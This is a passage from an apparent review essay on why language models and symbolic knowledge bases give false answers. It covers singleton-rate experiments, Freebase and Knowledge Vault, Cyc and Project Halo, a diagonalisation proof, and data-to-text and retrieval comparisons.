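The studies so far mostly rely on the frequencies already present in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled frequency to test the theorem that links false statements to the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. The training data contained 10,000 records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied how often records were repeated. As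 the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is approximately the singleton rate minus miscalibration. A hallucination rate that rises only half a percentage point for each percentage-point rise in the singleton rate fits this bound if miscalibration rises too, and Miao and Kearns found that it did.

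However, the errors arise differently from how the theorem describes. A bigram model can only join items that appeared next to each other in training, so every false record must be made of pieces of real ones. For example, a false record might begin with two actors from one film and continue with a different film that the second actor appeared in. These binding errors occur because the model predicts each item from only the one before it.

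For a fixed size, a data set with more singletons also has more distinct records, so a model has more facts to store and keep apart. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of limited memory.

Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four T5 and GPT-2 transformers, each with under a billion parameters, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer false statements and better accuracy. To reduce hallucination without changing the singleton rate, they also tried giving 5% of the biographies ten times the weight late in training. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions barely changed.

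This supports the theorem's claim that a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, but it is of little use to someone asking a model a question, because the hallucination rate covered text the model wrote unprompted. A model that keeps producing a few well-learned biographies will write fewer falsehoods without becoming more accurate about anyone else. The method was also unreliable. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%.

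### How a network learns facts about people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small transformer throughout its training on biographies of invented people. The network first learned how common each birthplace, university and employer was overall. Its accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a long plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The network started to connect people with their own details only after this plateau.

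During the plateau, the network was developing the attention patterns that retrieve details from a name. The researchers tested this by training a new network with attention patterns copied from one that had finished the plateau. The new network learned facts with no plateau.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others, because the network could develop these patterns on the frequent people and then use them for everyone. But the network took longer to learn about the rarest people. Training first on a small group and later on everyone worked better than using a single mixture throughout, especially when the data contained many people.

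Zucchet and colleagues also tested the network on people absent from its training data. Before the network learned facts about individuals, its predicted birthplaces for these people matched the distribution in the whole population, as a calibrated model's would. Once it began to learn individual facts, it also made confident false predictions about the unfamiliar people. Its confidence was lower than for people in the training data, but still higher than was justified.

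Facts about strangers had been missing from the training data from the start, so the gap alone can't explain this confidence. It appeared when the network learned to turn a name into a specific answer. The theorems about missing facts predict how often a model will be wrong about them, but they don't predict this confidence.

A model can also misstate a fact that its training text contained many times, if later training overwrote it. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on new people, its accuracy about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged the stored facts themselves. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented the loss.

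### Singletons in larger models

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) set the singleton rate for models with 12 billion and 20 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in discoveries, which, like hallucinations, are statements absent from the training text. They fine-tuned the models to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, desired properties and crystal structure. A singleton was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example.

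The more singletons the training data contained, the more often the models found the formulas of materials that entered the database later. When the 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, was also tested on unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training examples, more singletons led to both more correct new formulas and more false ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues addressed one weakness of the earlier experiments by varying the singleton rate while keeping the number of element combinations at 5,000. Discoveries still increased, so variety alone can't explain the effect. But the comparison measured discoveries, not false answers, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of hallucination.

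Chemical formulas also differ from birthdays because a model can use learned information about chemistry to make a good guess. A false formula may be a reasonable proposal that differs from the one on record. Despite the word "tracing" in its title, the study links a model's behaviour to a statistic of its whole training set, not to particular documents.

### False answers that repeat the training text

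Ravichander and colleagues searched training text for individual false claims. They checked whether the text contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither, and the results varied by subject.

Code packages gave the most evidence of copying. For each of eight models, a search of a public text collection found the names of between 38% and 72% of the nonexistent Python packages that the model had tried to use. The combined total for all eight models was 176 out of 367, or 48%.

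Few of these seem to have been false when someone wrote them. In the documents the researchers read, a name might refer to a file in the programmer's own project, part of a larger package, software for another programming language, or a package that had since become obsolete. The model used the name outside the context in which it was correct. Other matches, such as "my_class" and "your_module", are placeholders that occur in so much code that finding them in a collection is weak evidence of where a model learned them.

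Models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, and the two names rarely appeared in the same document in samples of three models' training data. Models also made errors about US senators' colleges, even though the correct college was often in the training data. The question may have encouraged these errors. It asked whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the right answer was always no, so a model that began with "yes" then had to name someone.

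Nobody can estimate from these cases what share of all false answers comes from copying, because the samples were small and OLMo was the only model whose training data was public. For the other models, the researchers searched collections that the developers might have used. They also didn't count outdated facts separately, though an old news article could easily lead a model to name a former officeholder as the current one.

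When a model copies claims from its training data, more coverage of a topic can lead to more false answers. A popular myth may appear in more documents than its correction, so a model that learned the text well would be more likely to repeat the myth. Frequency helps only when the repeated claim is true and the model can identify which context it belongs to.

### Why frequency affects both encoding and recall

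The experiments on small models show that gaps in coverage cause some errors. Deleting the documents about a fact made a 4.8-billion-parameter model less likely to state it, and changing how often facts were repeated changed how quickly and how well smaller networks learned them. The evidence for the largest models is only correlational, because larger and newer models usually have both more training text and better post-training, and outsiders can't vary these factors separately.

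One reason to expect the same effect in large models is that repetition has helped networks store facts at every size tested so far. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, for example, stored more information per parameter when each fact appeared more often in training. A single mention may encode a fact too weakly for a network to reproduce it, even when the network has spare capacity.

Frequent facts are also easier to recall once a model has stored them. They tend to occur in many wordings, so a question is more likely to match one, and a model can recall them in place of rarer facts that share the same words. The plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment suggests that frequent facts also help a model learn to retrieve facts in the first place, since the network acquired this ability by training on people who appeared often.

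In leading models, recall may now account for more of the gap between popular and rarer facts than encoding does, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Based on Calderon and colleagues' figures, Gemini-3-Pro without thinking had encoded and could recall about 84% of the facts from popular pages and 60% of those from little-viewed ones. If it had recalled the rarer encoded facts as reliably as the popular ones, the 60% would have been 80%. Roughly 20 points of the 24-point gap therefore come from recall and only about 4 from encoding.

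A correlation between a fact's frequency in the training data and a model's accuracy on it is hard to interpret, because it would appear if rare facts were absent, if the model lacked the capacity to store them, or if it had stored them but couldn't retrieve them. A developer could distinguish these explanations by adding invented biographies to a large model's pretraining text, some once, some ten times and some a thousand times, and then testing encoding, recall and abstention for each group.

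## How symbolic systems fail, and how they compare on the same tasks

Symbolic systems usually return nothing when a fact is missing, but they also give false answers. In direct comparisons with language models, the results depend heavily on how well a person or program turns language into records and queries.

If every record and rule in an explicit store is true, every answer the program derives from them is true as well. A user can also trace a mistake to a particular entry and correct it without changing unrelated answers. However, the entries may be false or may not cover the question.

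### Gaps in the records

Freebase, a public knowledge base that Google bought in 2010, lacked basic facts about most of the people it listed. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, describe it as the largest open-source knowledge base of its time, with 637 million facts about 40 million people, places and things. In October 2013 it had no place of birth for 71% of the people it listed and no nationality for 75%. A program that answered only from Freebase would have returned nothing when asked for either fact about most of these people.

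Less popular subjects had more gaps, as they do in training text. Volunteers and Wikipedia's fact boxes mostly supplied frequently mentioned facts about frequently mentioned subjects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic Knowledge in Freebase* (2014) found that the United States accounted for over 45% of the place names, and that more of them referred to Massachusetts than to China. So rare facts are a problem for symbolic stores too, but a store that lacks a fact usually returns no answer.

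### False, merged and outdated records

Google built Knowledge Vault to fill such gaps automatically. Its programs extracted facts from running text, page layout, tables and labels that webmasters had added. This produced 1.6 billion candidate records, each with an estimated probability of being true, and the estimates were well calibrated.

About 271 million records had a probability of at least 0.9, and a third of these were new to Freebase. If all 271 million had been at exactly 0.9, about 27 million would have been false. Many had higher probabilities, so the real number was lower, but a store of this size can still contain many false records. Running text was a poor source, with only 7.1 million of its 330 million candidates (2%) reaching 0.9.

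Dong and colleagues illustrate two sources of error with a hypothetical record that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. A spam website may have made the claim, or a program may have confused Obama with his father. The second mistake is a binding error, which identifiers should prevent, but only after a person or program has matched each name to the right identifier.

In 2021 Hristo Georgiev, a software engineer, reported a mistake of this kind in Google's search results. A search for his name returned a panel that showed his photograph beside the Wikipedia description of a Bulgarian serial killer with the same name. The panel came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a store similar to Freebase. A language model might make this mistake in one answer and not in the next, but a merged record produces it every time until someone splits the record.

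Writing every entry by hand avoids many of these errors, but perhaps not all. The computer scientist Ernest Davis presumes that nearly all the assertions in Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, are true, but in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) he suspects that its builders may have used some symbols inconsistently. If two assertions are true under slightly different meanings of the same symbol, a program that combines them could derive a falsehood.

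Correct records also go out of date. Dong and colleagues give the example of Google's chief executive, who was Eric Schmidt from 2001 to 2011 and then Larry Page. Freebase could attach start and end dates to such facts, but Knowledge Vault could not yet do so. The date of a web page is little help, because it doesn't show how long the fact remained true. Sundar Pichai replaced Page in 2015, so a record that listed Page without an end date would have been false from then on.

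### When a missing record counts as false

Knowledge Vault's developers needed false records to train it, but Freebase didn't supply any. They considered it dangerous to treat everything absent from Freebase as false, so they used a local version of the closed-world assumption. If Freebase gave at least one value for a subject and relation, they treated any value it didn't list as false, but if it gave none, they didn't label any value as true or false.

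This works for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but less well for film casts. Freebase often listed only the top five or so actors, while most films have 10 to 20, so the rule labelled true records about the others as false.

To find out how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues asked people to check a sample of records, then measured how often the system gave a true record a higher probability than a false one. It did so 95.9% of the time using the local closed-world labels and 86.9% using the human ones. The score of the component that predicted new facts from Freebase alone fell from 94.3% to 84.3%, a larger drop than for the component that read web pages, as one would expect if the Freebase component had learned Freebase's omissions along with its facts.

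Cyc uses a similar assumption to reduce the number of rules it needs. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would need about 100 million separate rules to tell apart the 10,000 most common types of living things. Its developers instead gave it the Linnaean classification and a single rule, by which Cyc assumes that two groups have no members in common if no chain of links places one inside the other. Cyc can then conclude that Bullwinkle, a moose, is not Mickey Mouse. The rule is reliable as long as the classification is complete. If someone had left out the link between a species and its genus, Cyc would conclude that no animal belongs to both.

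### Rules outside their range

A rule can also be wrong about cases its author didn't consider. Lenat and Marcus give the example of the rule that every person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. Even this rule must have an exception, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

A 2004 chemistry test included a more practical example. Project Halo, which the Seattle company Vulcan funded, asked three teams to encode 70 pages of a textbook as facts and rules. One exam question concerned the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. For an acid with dissociation constant Kₐ and concentration C, the usual shortcut for the concentration of hydrogen ions is

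[H⁺] = √(Kₐ × C)

Here Kₐ is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and C is 10⁻⁵, so the shortcut gives a hydrogen ion concentration of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid solution alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water supplies, which matter when the acid is so dilute. Including them gives a pH just below 7.

All three systems did badly on the exam question that asked whether a calculated value was acceptable and, if not, what had gone wrong. They had rules for chemistry, but probably no way to reason about the limits of their own methods.

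### Guessing missing facts with rules and with a network

Some symbolic systems deliberately use unreliable rules to fill gaps. Knowledge Vault, for example, learned from Freebase that people often attend the same college as a sibling. That rule was right 55% of the time, and a similar rule about spouses was right 41% of the time. The system treated such rules as evidence and combined them with information it had extracted from web pages.

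Web pages alone gave a probability of only 0.14 that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, which helped raise the estimate to 0.61. The conclusion was correct, but a program that stated everything above 0.5 as fact would sometimes name the wrong college for people because of where they grew up. Google's AI Overviews may have wrongly described Harry Shearer as British in much the same way, by giving him an attribute common among similar people.

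Dong and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict missing facts from the same records. The rules ranked a true record above a false one 88.4% of the time, and the network did so 88.2% of the time, so the rules gave no real advantage in accuracy when both methods had to guess. Combining the two raised the figure to 91.1%, so they must have made partly different mistakes. The rules were easier to inspect, since a person can read a rule about siblings but not a list of 60 numbers that represents one.

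### What Cyc cost and what it could do

Cyc's developers avoided most false entries by writing and checking assertions by hand, which took decades. The blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the cost at $200 million for about 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 each. Specialist knowledge can cost much more to encode. According to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, encoding the Halo textbook cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for 70 pages.

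Project Halo was one of the few outside tests of Cyc. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, competed against the research institute SRI International and the company Ontoprise. The teams spent four months encoding chemistry knowledge, and then their systems were tested on 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit. Three chemistry professors marked the answers.

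Most of the marks for correctness were above 40%, comparable to a score of 3 out of 5 on the real exam, where the students' average was 2.82. The Cyc-based system got just over half of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 70% for each of the others. It did slightly better than the others on the detailed questions but finished last overall. Ontoprise scored higher overall despite starting without an existing knowledge base, so Cyc's large store of common sense brought no clear benefit in chemistry. Some of Cyc's explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

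Ontoprise's experience also shows how hard it is to cover a subject by encoding a book. After the team encoded the textbook, its system could handle about 30% of the sample questions. Refining the knowledge base raised this to about 70%. The team had the relevant pages from the start but had not anticipated everything a question might require.

Speed was another difficulty for Cyc. Its logical language can express almost anything that people say, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that solves quadratic equations. When they all failed, it originally turned to a general theorem prover. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row timed out in the prover. About ten years before the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues switched it off, and the only effect they noticed was that Cyc sometimes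 ran a little faster.

Davis argues that Cyc should be measured mainly on coverage, because its entries are presumably true. But nobody has a representative sample of common-sense questions for measuring coverage. Cyc may lack the necessary knowledge, fail to draw the inference, take too long or choose an invalid answer, and outsiders can't easily tell how often each happens. The public version released in 2012 contained about two million facts, mostly classifications.

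When the company Lucid was bringing Cyc to market in 2016, Lenat attributed the timing partly to "the doneness of Cyc" (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). Davis wrote that year that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, although its customers must have been reasonably satisfied because they had paid for it for 30 years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* suggests that Cyc had little influence on research, possibly because it was a closed system. Cyc's record is therefore better evidence of the resources needed for coverage than of how often a carefully written knowledge base is wrong.

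### A proof that covers both kinds of system

Some errors would remain however much money was spent. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that for any language model there is some set of correct answers that it fails to reproduce. They use diagonalisation, the method Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a list of systems and a list of questions. A table records each system's answer to each question, and its last row gives the correct answers:

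| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| System 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| System 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The last row contains the opposite of each answer on the diagonal, in bold. System 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, system 2 on question 2, and system 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list, as long as a program can generate it. If hᵢ is the i-th system and sᵢ the i-th question, the correct answers are

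f(sᵢ) = any answer other than hᵢ(sᵢ)

Xu and colleagues treat each stage of a model's training as a separate system, so their argument still applies to a model after more training. They also show how to choose the correct answers so that each system is wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question i must differ from the answers given by all the systems up to the i-th, so the questions need more than two possible answers.

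The proof requires only that each system be a program that eventually gives an output for every input, so it applies to a knowledge base with written rules as well as to a neural network.

The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof first fixes the systems and then chooses the correct answers so that each system fails. Real facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, aren't chosen to contradict a system such as DeepSeek-V3, and a simple table can get every birthday right for any finite list. The theorem shows that no system is right under every possible set of correct answers, but not that every system gets ordinary facts wrong, or how often. A 2025 reply argues, in the words of its title, that "hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible".

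In first-order logic, which has variables and words such as "all" and "some", either one statement follows from another or it doesn't, but no program can always decide which. A theorem prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may run forever if none does. A system that must always answer yes or no will therefore sometimes be wrong. To avoid this, a designer can set a time limit and have the program return "unknown", as Cyc in effect does when it abandons a query.

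Some problems are solvable but take too long. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than a million when n is 20. A language model whose computing time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once n is large enough. A conventional program can keep running until it has listed them all, although this may take longer than the user is willing to wait.

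The result depends on how abstention is counted. In the formal proof, "I don't know" is an error if the correct answer is something else. Xu and colleagues nevertheless accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. They apply their conclusion to useful models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) is stricter, and counts it as a failure when a model refuses a request for a sentence it cannot generate. That seems right, but a system can fail a task without stating a falsehood. The question-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe fails most tasks but never hallucinates.

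Xu and colleagues also exempt models that consult an outside knowledge base, because these get information from something other than training examples. But a model and its database together form a single program, and if that program always answers, the diagonal argument applies to it too. The practical benefit of a database is that people can add facts as they learn them, without retraining the model.

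### Turning records into sentences

Researchers can compare neural and symbolic systems most directly by giving both the same records to put into words. Any claim in the output that the records don't support then counts as an error, even if it is true. This measures faithfulness to the input rather than truth, but if the records are correct, an unfaithful sentence will often be false.

In an early comparison, Sam Wiseman and colleagues (2017) generated reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. A simple template-filling system gave the statistics more accurately than neural models did, but the neural reports read more like human writing. The E2E contest, which began the same year, found a similar trade-off in descriptions of restaurants. Many neural entries were fluent but left out or changed details unless their designers had added a check on the content.

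Copying remained a weakness in later neural models. *SPOR* (2024) trained models to describe records, replaced values in the input, and checked whether the models copied the new values correctly. On WebNLG, a collection of records paired with human descriptions, T5-large succeeded 89% of the time and GPT-2-large 78%. On the restaurant data, T5-large reached 96%, but BART-large reached only 29%. A template can't fail this test, because it inserts whatever value is in the record.

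Larger general-purpose models produced better text. *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with the best system from the 2020 WebNLG contest and with descriptions written by people. When GPT-3.5 was given a few examples, human raters gave it the highest average marks for fluency and for including every fact.

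Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, compared such models with a rule-based program written by language models. One model designed the program, another wrote it, and others created tests, checked the results and decided what to rewrite. The finished programs averaged 168 lines of Python and needed no language model to run. Six specialists then examined 100 descriptions from each system:

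| System | Unsupported facts | Minor errors, such as misspelt names | Omitted facts | Awkward or ungrammatical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on human descriptions | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given instructions | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |

The study is small, so finding no errors in 100 descriptions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Current language models are also much stronger than Llama 3.3. Even so, the rules eliminated the observed hallucinations without making the text noticeably less fluent. They left out facts just as often as Llama did, so the gain came from adding fewer unsupported facts.

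The program was also easy to inspect. Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. They succeeded every time, in an average of 9.6 seconds. They also repaired all the omissions the specialists had found, almost always in under five minutes each, whereas nobody can repair a single omission in Llama by editing one line of code.

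Rules still depend on whoever writes them. In an earlier experiment, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), rules written by a language model produced fewer minor hallucinations than two neural systems, but human raters still found several hallucinations, which people then had to fix. In the later study, some programs made errors on new test sets because their rules did not cover a change in date format that a person would hardly notice.

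### When a record conflicts with what the model learned

The new test sets also show when a language model is likely to misreport a record. One contained true facts, another described invented people and things, and a third swapped names within true records, which made them false. The systems had to describe each record as given. Llama 3.3 also acted as the judge and looked for unsupported facts:

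| Input | Descriptions by Llama 3.3 with unsupported facts | Descriptions by the GPT-4.1 rules with unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| True records | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Records about invented entities | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Records with swapped names | 20.9% | 6.9% |

Llama had no trouble with unfamiliar names. Its errors increased when the records contradicted facts it had probably learned in training. It may have replaced some details in the records with ones stored in its parameters.

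Part of the increase could come from judging errors, because Llama may have marked faithful descriptions as unsupported when the record itself was false. The program's results give a rough estimate of how much. The program has no learned facts to insert, so mistakes by the judge or formatting problems could account for the 3.5-percentage-point rise in its error rate. Llama's error rate rose by 18 points, which is probably too much for the same causes to explain.

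This matters for document retrieval because people often use it to correct or update what a model learned in training. If a company has a new chief executive, for example, the retrieved record contradicts the older text in the training data, and a model is more likely to misreport the record than when the two agree.

### Finding the right record

In the data-to-text tests, the researchers chose the records, but a system that answers questions has to find them first. With document retrieval, a search program finds them. In a query-writing system, the model translates the question into a database query, a conventional program runs it, and the model may then put the result into words.

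Retrieval reduces false answers without eliminating them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal documents before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a search. Some errors occurred because the search returned a case that didn't apply, and others because the model misread a relevant case.

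Those tools used models from 2024, and newer models may make fewer reading mistakes. In *Scientist QA*, most of the settings tested produced no errors once the prompt contained the right profiles, but that result doesn't measure how often a search would have found them.

A database returns exactly what a query specifies, but a language model can write the wrong query. Jinyang Li and colleagues introduced a test of query writing called BIRD in 2023, with 12,751 questions about 95 databases. ChatGPT's queries returned the right result for about 40% of the test questions, compared with 93% for human experts. By 2025 the best systems on the public leaderboard had passed 75%. These scores measure how well questions were translated into queries, since the databases ran each query as written.

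In Project Halo, the teams had two weeks to translate the exam questions by hand into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor lost information. The chemistry scores therefore did not measure translation, which a language model would now have to perform.

A query can return a false answer even when every record is correct. Given the question of who supervised Tomas Leary, a model might reverse the relation and write a query for the person Leary supervised. The department's database would then return Oda Brandt, a false answer that can be traced to a true record. Similarly, if two people are named Ines Varga and the model uses the wrong one's identifier to look up a birthday, the database will return the other's birthday.

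### Errors removed, silenced and moved

If a query contains the right identifier and relation, exact records prevent swapped attributes, inconsistent answers, invented entries and facts that can be retrieved in only one direction. However, they need more storage and take a great deal of work to build.

Symbolic systems also lack many rare facts. Freebase, for example, has no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. But because the records are explicit, a program can return nothing when one is missing instead of guessing. That benefit disappears if designers treat missing records as false or fill the gaps with unreliable rules.

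Using a symbolic system can move errors of reference and interpretation to the steps that convert language into symbols. A program that builds a knowledge base may merge two people with the same name into one entry, and a language model that writes queries may choose the wrong person. If the model also turns the result into prose, it may replace a correct value with one it learned in training.

An empty result can hide some of these mistakes. If a model writes a query with the wrong identifier, the database may return nothing, as it would if the fact were missing. The user then sees "I don't know" and can't tell that the database had the answer. Under the closed-world assumption, the same mistake in a yes-or-no question would produce a definite "no".
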